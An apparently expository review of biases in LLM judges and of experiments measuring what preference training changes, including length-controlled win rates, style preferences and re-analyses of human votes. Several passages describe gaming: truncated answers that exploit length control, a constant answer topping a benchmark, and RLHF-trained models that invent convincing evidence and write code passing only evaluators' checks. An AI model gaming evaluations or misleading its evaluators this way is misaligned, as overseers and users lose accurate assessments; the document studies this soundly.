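Researchers have tried harder to correct judges' preference for longer answers than any other bias. Dubois and colleagues showed how large its effect could be by giving models an extra instruction. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible, it won only 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers. When they told it to answer with as much detail as possible, the same model won 64.3%.

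Their correction uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several quantities. Let *q* be the probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer to prompt *x*. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_\Delta}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x$$

The first term, *θ*, is the tested model's general strength compared with the reference model. The second is the effect of length, where Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, *σ*<sub>Δ</sub> is the standard deviation of that difference, and *φ* is the strength of the effect. Because tanh levels off for large values, making a very long answer even longer has little effect. In the last term, *γ* is the difficulty of the prompt and *ψ* is how much the tested model's results depend on that difficulty.

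The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each prompt from the results of all models on the leaderboard.
2. Find the values of *θ*, *φ* and *ψ* that best predict the judge's verdicts on the tested model.
3. Set the length term to zero, recalculate *q* for every prompt and take the average.

Suppose *θ* is −0.4, *φ* is 1, and the difficulty of the prompt has no effect. If the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The sum is 0.36, which corresponds to a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40%. According to the regression, the model is more likely to win than lose only because its answer is longer.

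The result keeps the symmetry of an ordinary win rate but can differ greatly from it. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which tended to write short answers, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places.

Dubois and colleagues report two main gains. The score agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's ranking, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94 across 38 models. Their test put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at about 7%, so the improvement is likely but not certain. The score also became harder to manipulate. Its "gameability", which they define as the spread of a model's scores across the concise, standard and detailed instructions relative to their average, fell from 26% to 10%. GPT-4 Turbo's scores now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

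The correction also created a new loophole. A developer could cut every answer down to a few characters, except those that were about as long as the reference answer and much better. The regression would attribute the losses to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, and the altered answers had a plain win rate of 3.7% but a controlled one of 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of *φ*, which reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain rate. Automatic tests had other weaknesses too. In 2024, a constant answer unrelated to the prompts reached a top score.

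### Objections to length control

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if a model has written both long and short answers. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, point out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. If all of a model's answers are longer than the reference answers, there is no evidence of how good they would be at equal length, so the length-controlled win rate is an extrapolation.

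D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect this affected one of their results. After they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from a stronger model, its answers became 1,883 characters longer on average and its controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points. On a test with known correct answers, it gained at most 2.5 points. Another of their models gained 7.7 points on that test but only 5.1 points in controlled win rate. But on a later version of the test, the two models' gains were within a point of each other, so the evidence is weak.

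A model's answer length can still affect its score. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers from Meta and New York University trained a version of Llama-3-8B to obey word limits. When they varied the limits, its controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. That six-point range is larger than the 3.5-point gain that Qu and colleagues reported for their new training method.

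The paper argues more broadly that many requests have no single right length. A question about the tennis player Coco Gauff might call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on who is asking and on what device. The researchers therefore put a word limit in each request and counted any answer that exceeded it as a loss. GPT-4 Turbo's April 2024 version exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on only 7%, which their controlled win rates on the ordinary test, 55.0% and 22.9%, had not revealed. Someone who needs answers to fit a small screen might be better off with Llama, despite its much lower win rate.

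Another objection is that length control can remove something people want. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts in several ways and compared each version with its standard answers. For three of the versions, they also asked people to choose between the two. For the "enhanced" answers in the table, they told GPT-4 to be detailed, relevant and logical.

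| GPT-4's answers | Win rate with human judges | Plain win rate with GPT-4 as judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The plain win rate is within about five points of the human figure each time, while the controlled one is off by 7 to 24 points. This is consistent with the controlled rate's better correlation with Chatbot Arena, because the two comparisons measure different things. Dubois and colleagues wanted to rank models, and asking a model for more detail doesn't make it more capable, so for their purpose a score near 50% in all three rows would be right. For a user who wants to know which answers people prefer, the plain win rate is the better guide here.

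Hu and colleagues also tested whether the judge rewarded length itself or what usually comes with it. When they repeated each of GPT-4's answers three times, the win rate fell below 50%. It also fell when they asked for long answers full of unrelated details. Similarly, when Feuer and colleagues added genuine references to a model's answers, its score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the references unnecessary. These judges seem to have rewarded relevant information more than word count. Since longer answers usually contain more information, a correction for length also removes some credit for content.

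As an alternative, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, from under 200 words to between 800 and 1,000, and compared each tested answer with one of similar length. The judge's win rates then came within about one point of the human ones. For Tülu 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, this method reduced DPO's measured gain from 8.3 points to 7.0, so length explained only a small part of that improvement. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a reference answer may get worse when GPT-4 has to stretch or shorten it to fit a range.

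### Judges of 2025 and 2026

All the judges in the editing and length experiments above date from 2023 or 2024. Their results are now only of historical interest, except to readers of papers that still use the same judges. Two studies from 2026 test newer models, though none of those models was released in 2026.

Judges' preference for longer answers has become less uniform. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) expanded 50 answers to almost three times their length in a way that should have made the two versions tie. The share of pairs on which a judge preferred the long version, minus the share on which it preferred the short one, was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of six, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers could be chance. When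 Soumik cut answers off so that the longer version was more complete, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

Judges still tend to favor longer answers. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges, including GPT-5, and ten favored the longer answer more often than the human annotators did. Because this study compared existing answers instead of edited ones, the longer answers may also have differed in other ways that the judges liked.

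Soumik found a stronger and more consistent preference for formatting when he presented the same content as plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bold type and bullet points. On the same scale, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.40 for Llama, but only 0.10 for GPT-4o. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people preferred Markdown 57% of the time, and the four judges other than GPT-4o preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. The sample is too small to say much about the judge at 73%, but 97% is far above the rate for the two people.

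A judge with such a leaning can still agree well with people if the feature it favors usually accompanies the better answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows this with models that judge answers about images. These judges favored the more informative answer even when it was wrong about the image. On a test where informativeness was misleading in 32% of cases, they picked the right answer more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to just above chance. Dubois and colleagues warn that developers can cause a similar shift by training models to score well on a test, because a feature that used to indicate quality may then stop doing so.

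Dubois and colleagues suggest that analysts could handle the judge's other leanings by adding more terms to the regression. With a term for bullet points, for example, the regression would estimate the win rate at equal use of bullet points. But the analyst has to know which feature to add, and the length-controlled win rate doesn't show which one. If a new model uses more bullet points and the judge likes them, its controlled win rate can rise even if its answers haven't become longer or better.

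## Experiments that train a model and measure several behaviors

Experiments with edited answers can show what a judge rewards, but not what a model learns from those rewards. To find that out, researchers measure several behaviors before and after training the model on preferences. If a rising win rate indicates general improvement, most of the other measures should rise too.

### Higher win rates and lower knowledge scores

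Feuer and colleagues ran this test on three versions of Llama-3-8B. Each had gone through supervised fine-tuning on a different public dataset: Tulu, Magpie or UltraChat. They compared each version with one that had also gone through DPO on about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. (Magpie with DPO is the model whose answers they edited in the experiment on style.)

Besides the Arena-Hard-Auto win rate, the researchers measured performance on SOS-Bench, their collection of existing tests with known correct answers. It has 22,550 questions on what they call world knowledge, which includes math and reasoning, 740 on following instructions, and 129,090 on safety. All scores in the table are percentages, and the margins of error are at the 95% confidence level.

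| Model | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 ± 0.5 | 43.8 ± 3.6 | 50.6 ± 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Tulu with DPO | 24.5 ± 0.5 | 44.5 ± 3.6 | 51.0 ± 0.3 | 12.4 |
| *Change* | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | 23.6 ± 0.5 | 36.6 ± 3.4 | 43.9 ± 0.3 | 18.0 |
| Magpie with DPO | 21.8 ± 0.5 | 38.5 ± 3.4 | 48.9 ± 0.3 | 40.8 |
| *Change* | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
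| UltraChat | 23.2 ± 0.5 | 41.4 ± 3.5 | 47.9 ± 0.3 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat with DPO | 21.4 ± 0.5 | 39.4 ± 3.5 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 13.8 |
| *Change* | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The margins apply to single scores. If two scores have independent errors, the margin for their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which is about 0.7 points for world knowledge, 5 for instruction following and 0.4 for safety. All three losses of world knowledge exceed their margin. None of the changes in instruction following does, so Magpie's gain of 1.9 points and UltraChat's loss of 2.0 could both be noise. On safety, Magpie's gain is much larger than the margin, UltraChat's is slightly larger, and Tulu's is about equal to it. The true margins are probably somewhat narrower, because both models in each pair answered the same questions.

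These margins account only for the choice of test questions, and scores might also vary between training runs. Feuer and colleagues' UltraChat model averaged 18.5% on LiveBench, one of the component tests, while a Princeton group's model trained on the same dataset averaged 14.1%. That gap is larger than any loss of knowledge in the table, though the two groups may have used different settings.

An appendix compares five methods of preference optimization, all starting from the UltraChat model. Here they are in order of win rate:

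| Method | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| KTO | 22.1 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| ORPO | 23.6 | 42.9 | 43.1 | 11.5 |
| RDPO | 21.7 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 13.6 |
| DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 46.8 | 13.8 |
| IPO | 21.3 | 38.6 | 48.5 | 15.7 |

Every method more than doubled the win rate. IPO raised it most and had the lowest scores for knowledge and instruction following. ORPO was the only method that didn't reduce the knowledge score, but it lowered the safety score by 4.8 points, which readers couldn't tell from its win rate of 11.5%.

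The two tables also contradict each other. In the main table, DPO raises UltraChat's safety score by 0.6 points, but in the appendix it lowers the score by 1.1. The starting win rate is 9.2% in the main table and 4.4% in the appendix. The main table's figure of 48.5 for DPO matches the appendix's figure for IPO, so someone may have copied the wrong row. We therefore don't know whether DPO made the UltraChat model safer or less safe.

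Win rates would also be a poor guide for someone choosing between the finished models. Magpie with DPO is 28 points ahead of Tulu with DPO on Arena-Hard but behind it on the other three measures, each time by more than the margin of error. Models trained on larger supervised datasets tended to score higher on those three measures, but Arena-Hard scores didn't follow this pattern.

Magpie with DPO could still be the more useful model for some people. Good answers to Arena-Hard's technical requests need clear explanations and a sensible structure, which a test with one correct answer per question hardly measures. Some of the 22.8 points may therefore reflect a real improvement and the rest the judge's bias toward certain styles, but the table doesn't show how much comes from each.

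The safety score has the same weakness as a win rate, because it averages twelve tests. A test of social stereotypes supplies 58,500 of the questions, or 45%. Others measure toxic language, compliance with harmful requests and needless refusals, and one counts correct answers about hazardous subjects against the model. A gain of five points could come from any of these. Feuer and colleagues publish the results for each test, so readers can check which ones changed.

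These results all come from models with 8 billion parameters and a single preference dataset. Feuer and colleagues note that researchers who found a similar loss of knowledge in 2022 reported it only for small models.

### Five behaviors, stage by stage

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured five behaviors at every stage of training, because a before-and-after comparison doesn't show which stage caused a change. They started with four pretrained models: Llama-7B and the 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open research models. Their data were about 100,000 pairs of answers that annotators had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic.

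The researchers first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained one copy with DPO and another with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers commonly use for RLHF.

| Behavior | Measure | Result after PPO or DPO | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Highest toxicity among five continuations of each of about 1,200 provocative sentence openings | No clear change | None |
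| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 stereotyped statements the model agreed with | Rose from under 40% to over 80% | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Recognition of wrong acts | Share of 983 wrong acts the model failed to call wrong | Fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Both stages |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions that invite common false beliefs | Fell by 25% | Supervised fine-tuning |
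| Privacy | How often the model revealed personal details after the user had called them private (1,800 prompts) | Leaks rose by 12% | PPO or DPO |

Li and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 31% for wrong acts. The share of missed acts fell by 18.5 percentage points with PPO and 16.5 with DPO, which is 33% and 29% of the starting value. After training, the models still missed about four in ten wrong acts. The 150% increase that Li and colleagues report for stereotypes must also be relative, since no share can rise by 150 percentage points.

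The results for stereotypes and for wrong acts may have the same cause, which is that the models learned to say "yes" more often. In the stereotype test, Li and colleagues asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and "yes" counted as biased. In the ethics test, they asked whether an act was wrong, and "yes" was always correct because all 983 acts were wrong. Saying "yes" more often would therefore worsen a model's results on the first test and improve them on the second. Li and colleagues suggest that training on helpfulness makes models more inclined to agree with users, but they use this only to explain the rise in bias. Including some harmless acts in the ethics test would have shown whether the models had become better at telling right from wrong.

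The toxicity result shows how the effects of two training stages can cancel out. Of the preferred answers in the data, 5.7% were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred answers made the models slightly more toxic, because some of those answers were toxic. PPO and DPO, which also use the rejected answers, then brought toxicity back down. A comparison of only the first and last models would have shown almost no change in toxicity.

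Stereotyping and truthfulness worsened mostly before PPO or DPO began. Those methods were therefore not the main cause, although the supervised stage before them used the preferred answers from the same dataset. The experiments also started from pretrained models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so some of the changes may come simply from learning to act as an assistant.

The models' answers also became less varied at each stage. Li and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer continuations. Llama-7B's perplexity fell from 6.38 to 6.10 after supervised fine-tuning and to 5.72 after PPO. A test that collects one answer per prompt can't detect this loss of variety, which matters to someone who asks for ten different story ideas.

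Li and colleagues' experiment shows that preference data can change several behaviors in different directions. They report no win rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether a judge would have preferred the resulting models. They expect similar trends in larger models, because earlier research found that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy. That finding is a reason to test larger models, but it doesn't show that they would follow the same trends.

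### Approval and correctness

People's approval can also rise when the answers don't improve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared approval with correctness on two tasks. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. In the programming task, it had to write a Python program that passed every official test, 34 on average.

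Wen and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and then trained them with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

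Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. For each task, both groups judged outputs from the model before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which version had written them. They earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
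|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last two columns cover only questions that both models got wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and still made more mistakes, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

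The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests evaluators tried. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its error was easy to find because the code was clearly organized.

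As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness alone and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the model had learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it well, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. A reader who saw only approval rates would have missed the improvement here and inferred a false one in the main experiment.

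The reading results have a serious problem, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article on ICLR Blogposts, examined the code and found that it cut off the passages after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage at all. Because the model in training usually could not find the right answer and the reward could not favor it, sounding more convincing was almost the only way for the model to increase its reward.

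Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, but supplied complete passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. The reward rose during training, as before, but this time accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the passages.

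One of the original researchers replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full text of the story either. But those judges, unlike the reward models, had other help in checking an argument. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation or the other reading experiment. They looked only briefly at programming, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

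The original reading experiment is therefore evidence about training in which the model doesn't have the facts and the reward isn't based on them. It doesn't measure how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The rerun shows even more clearly why separate measures are needed. The reward rose in both versions, and only the accuracy figures showed that the model had learned to find the right answer in just one of them.

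### A win rate for each behavior

Win rates can also measure behaviors separately, if the judge compares answers on one behavior at a time. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) did this for motivational interviewing, a counseling style that helps people change habits such as heavy drinking. When a client argues against changing, the counselor should respect the client's view but keep the subject open. Counselors can fail by confronting the client or by giving in.

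Chen and colleagues took moments when clients resisted from transcripts of counseling sessions and built pairs of replies for DPO. The preferred reply neither confronted the client nor gave in. The rejected reply was confrontational in one dataset and gave in to the client in another. They trained three open models on these pairs and tested them on 142 such moments from sessions on other topics. For each moment, they used a language model to judge whether the trained or the original model's reply better kept the session's goal in view and, separately, which better respected the client's autonomy.

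These are the win rates after training against confrontation, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Keeping the session's goal | Respecting the client |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 55% |

The first win rate was below 50% in all nine runs. The second was clearly above 50% for Qwen3 and Llama, but Qwen2.5's 51% was indistinguishable from no change. If the judge had made one overall choice and given both aims equal weight, Qwen3 might have scored about 50%, and readers would have concluded that the training had no effect.

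In one exchange that illustrates this trade-off, a client says that he has five or six beers, but over a whole evening. The original Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about it. The trained model called his remark a good point and did not raise that concern. After training, the share of Qwen3's replies with directive phrases such as "you should" also fell, from 31.0% to 22.1%.

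Training against giving in had no clear effect on any model, because the models already gave in rarely (in 3% to 8.5% of replies). Training against confrontation had a larger effect when Chen and colleagues let training move Qwen3 further from its starting point. With the weakest restraint they tried, Qwen3's win rate was 26% for keeping the goal and 73% for respecting the client.

The study also shows an advantage of win rates. Chen and colleagues first had a judge rate each reply from 0 to 3, but the original Qwen3 already averaged 2.92 for keeping the goal. Because scores were so near the maximum, the ratings showed no clear difference after training, while direct comparisons did.

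It is less certain that the judge measured the right thing. Three people with counseling training rated a sample of replies, and their agreement on how well each reply kept the goal in view was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on respect was 0.42. In direct comparisons, their majority agreed with the judge 76% of the time on the goal and 71% on respect, excluding ties. Some of the loss may also be harmless, since pursuing the goal harder isn't always good. Real counselors in sessions that experts had rated as poor scored slightly higher on this measure than those in good sessions.

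Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of persistence to preference optimization, because instructing Qwen3 to respect the client raised the win rate for respect to 81% and left the win rate for keeping the goal at 45%. The instruction was clearly the better way to gain respect. But the 45% has a margin of about eight points, so it doesn't show that the instruction reduced persistence less than DPO, which scored 40%. Supervised fine-tuning on good replies alone lowered the win rate for keeping the goal to 35%, so the loss evidently doesn't require preference optimization.

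### What training strengthens inside a model

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) examines a model's internal activity, whereas the experiments above measure what models write. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something people can name, such as flattery or code syntax.

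Ferrao and colleagues used the instruction-tuned 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They left the model unchanged and trained a small add-on that strengthens or weakens features for each token. They trained it on the UltraFeedback dataset with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. They could then see which features the add-on had learned to adjust.

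They had a language model sort the features by their descriptions. "Style" features cover things like punctuation, lists and formatting, while "alignment" features cover ethics, safety and honesty. In the smaller model, the add-on increased style features from 19% to about 50% of all active features and reduced alignment features from 23% to 13%. In the larger model, style features rose from 12% to 42% and alignment features fell from 19% to 9%.

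A feature can be active without helping to reduce the training loss, so Ferrao and colleagues also switched off the adjustments to one group of features at a time and measured how much of the improvement in the loss disappeared. Without the style adjustments, the smaller model lost 58% of its improvement and the larger one lost 21%. Without the alignment adjustments, they lost 1% and 6%, respectively. Style clearly mattered more than honesty or safety in both models, though it mattered much less in the larger model than in the smaller one. Even with both groups switched off, the larger model kept more than half of its improvement, so other features must account for much of it.

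This fits the evidence that judges reward style, but the steered models performed badly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 8.5% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 34.7% to 0.2% for the larger one. The larger model's score on a math test fell from 76% to zero. The add-on had learned to separate preferred from rejected answers in the stored pairs, but it ruined the answers the model wrote itself. Ordinary fine-tuning with SimPO can produce coherent models, so it may not rely on the same features to the same extent.

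Ferrao and colleagues then retrained the add-on without access to style features. The larger model's win rate recovered only to 5.6%. On TruthfulQA, the truthfulness test that Li and colleagues also used, the smaller model scored 60.1%, compared with 56.1% when style features were available, and the larger model scored 62.8%, compared with 62.1%. The larger model's difference is too small to support much of a conclusion. The sorting of features was also imperfect, with moderate to good agreement with human labels.

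### Where the experiments disagree

Ferrao and colleagues also tested both Gemma models after ordinary, full fine-tuning with SimPO. These results are easier to compare with the other experiments, but they are mixed.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B before | Gemma 2 2B after | Gemma 2 9B before | Gemma 2 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 30.1% | 50.3% | 33.9% | 58.2% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 55.8% | 61.4% | 61.0% | 59.4% |
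| Math (GSM8K) | 53.5% | 4.4% | 75.7% | 77.8% |

Li and colleagues found a clear loss in truthfulness, but in Ferrao and colleagues' experiment the smaller Gemma model gained 5.6 points and the larger one lost 1.6. The methods differ in almost every respect. Li and colleagues started from pretrained models and used Anthropic's conversations, while Ferrao and colleagues started from Gemma models that Google had already trained as assistants. Li and colleagues scored their models by asking them to repeat the correct option, while the Gemma scores come from a version of the test that measures how much probability a model gives to true answers. A change in "truthfulness" therefore means little unless the reader knows the data, the starting model and the scoring method.

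The gains in general knowledge may not contradict the losses that Feuer and colleagues found. The original models scored only 30% and 34% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. These scores are suspiciously low and may understate the models' general knowledge, for example because the models didn't answer in the expected format. In that case, fine-tuning may have improved the format of their answers without adding any knowledge.

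The smaller model lost nearly all its math ability and the larger one lost none, but size may not explain the difference. Ferrao and colleagues trained the smaller model themselves and downloaded the larger one from SimPO's developers, who may have chosen better settings. At 9 billion parameters, the larger model is the largest in any of the five original experiments. Testing whether larger models avoid such losses would require training several sizes with the same data and equally careful tuning.

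## Re-analyses of the votes behind win rates

Votes that people have already cast also provide evidence about which behaviors win. The votes rarely come with reasons, so analysts record features of the answers, such as whether they refuse the request or use headings, and test which features correlate with winning.

### Finding features without a checklist

An analyst who decides in advance to count bullet points will learn only about bullet points. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, describe a method that needs no such list. They applied it to seven collections of preferences, after removing requests with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding questions. It works like this:

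1. An embedding model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers, so that answers with similar content get similar numbers. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's describes how the two differ, though in a form nobody can read.
2. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Ferrao and colleagues used on a model's internal activity, breaks each difference down into 32 features. About four of them are active for a typical pair, and a feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.
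3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes in plain language what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then applies this description to 300 other pairs. If its verdicts don't correlate with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature. About 20 of the 32 survive in an average collection.
4. A logistic regression estimates how strongly each feature goes with winning when the answers are equally long.

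The formula for the regression is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

where *z* is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, *ℓ* is the difference in word count, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are the values that best fit the votes. Because *β* is hard to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into percentage points. They take the predicted win rate of answers that have more of the feature than their opponent and subtract the predicted win rate of answers that have less. A result of −31 points therefore means winning about 34.5% of comparisons instead of 65.5%. It doesn't mean a fall from 50% to 19%.

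### What wins in each collection

These are some of the results. PRISM and Community Alignment are research collections whose annotators talked with models about values and contested topics.

| Source of the votes | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses Markdown headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
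| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 | 9% |
| Anthropic's conversations | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| Anthropic's conversations | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

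Chatbot Arena's visitors and Anthropic's annotators voted in opposite ways on answers to harmful requests. In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer typically refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe material. Voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Anthropic's annotators tended to vote against answers that complied. Developers often train a model on a mix of several collections of votes, and the model's win rate wouldn't show which of the two attitudes it had learned.

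The largest effect in the table is the 34-point penalty for mentioning sustainability. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked. That is a likelier explanation than hostility to environmentalism, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically left or center. But a model trained on these votes could learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

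Estimates like these show how different changes can produce the same win rate. Suppose a model and its opponent are evenly matched, except that the model refuses 20% of requests and the opponent answers all of them. If the model stops refusing, its win rate on those requests rises from 34.5% to 50%, which adds 3.1 points to the total. Suppose another model, also evenly matched, starts using Markdown on a third of its requests while its opponent writes plain prose. Its win rate there rises from 50% to about 59.5%, which adds 3.2 points. Both gains are close to the 3.5 points that Qu and colleagues reported for their training method, and a reader who saw only the total couldn't tell them apart. (The example assumes that the features cause the wins.)

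In August 2024, the voting site introduced "style control", which adds differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages to its Bradley–Terry regression. Like length control on AlpacaEval, this corrects only for the features in the regression, so the penalty for refusing stays in the ratings.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues measured how well their features predict votes using AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair that answer A won than to a random pair that answer A lost. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, while a reward model trained on the same votes averaged 0.766, an estimate of how predictable the votes are. The features therefore achieve about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They also have names, which the reward model does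 not provide for what it uses to predict votes.

Some Community Alignment annotators wrote down why they chose an answer. The method never used these explanations, yet 60% of them matched at least one of the four features active in that pair of answers. By comparison, 33% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features.

All of these results are correlations. An answer that refuses is usually also shorter and less informative, and the regression controls only for length. The features' plain-language names are also approximate. The refusal feature was active in 16% of Arena pairs, but a language model asked to look for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. The feature probably also picks up evasive or partial answers, so the −31 points may not apply to a plain "I can't help with that".

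The researchers ruled out explicit refusals as the cause of the effect for avoidance of sexual content. When they removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, the size of the effect didn't change.

### What happened when researchers changed the votes

Correlations don't show why people voted as they did, but Movva and colleagues tested how those votes affect a reward model trained on them. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They trained one reward model on the original votes and others on the altered votes, then tested them on RewardBench 2, a set of questions for which a reward model should score the best answer highest.

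The abstract reports a safety gain of "+37%", meaning 37 percentage points. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a relative increase of more than 400%. The starting value matters more than either figure because it is far below the 25% that guessing would have given. The reward model trained on the original votes had therefore learned to prefer unsafe answers. After the change, it still got more than half the safety questions wrong. Accuracy on the other parts of the test, including math and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

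This is good evidence that a small set of votes caused much of the safety problem. But the evidence concerns a reward model, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with that model.

The same swap also changed the ranking of existing models. When the researchers recalculated the ratings using the same answers, changing only how much credit models got for refusing, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

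### Written rules for small groups of voters

A sparse autoencoder needs thousands of pairs, more than any single voter supplies. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works with a handful. A language model reads one pair at a time and proposes rules that would explain the vote, such as "select the more polite output". The program merges near-duplicate rules, tests how often each one picks the actual winner, and keeps the best. Another language model then tries to reproduce the votes from this short list of rules, called a "constitution".

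The researchers reversed all the votes in a set of human judgments from AlpacaEval to check whether the rules contained real information. Without rules, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed votes. With rules derived from 65 of the reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed votes on 65 other pairs.

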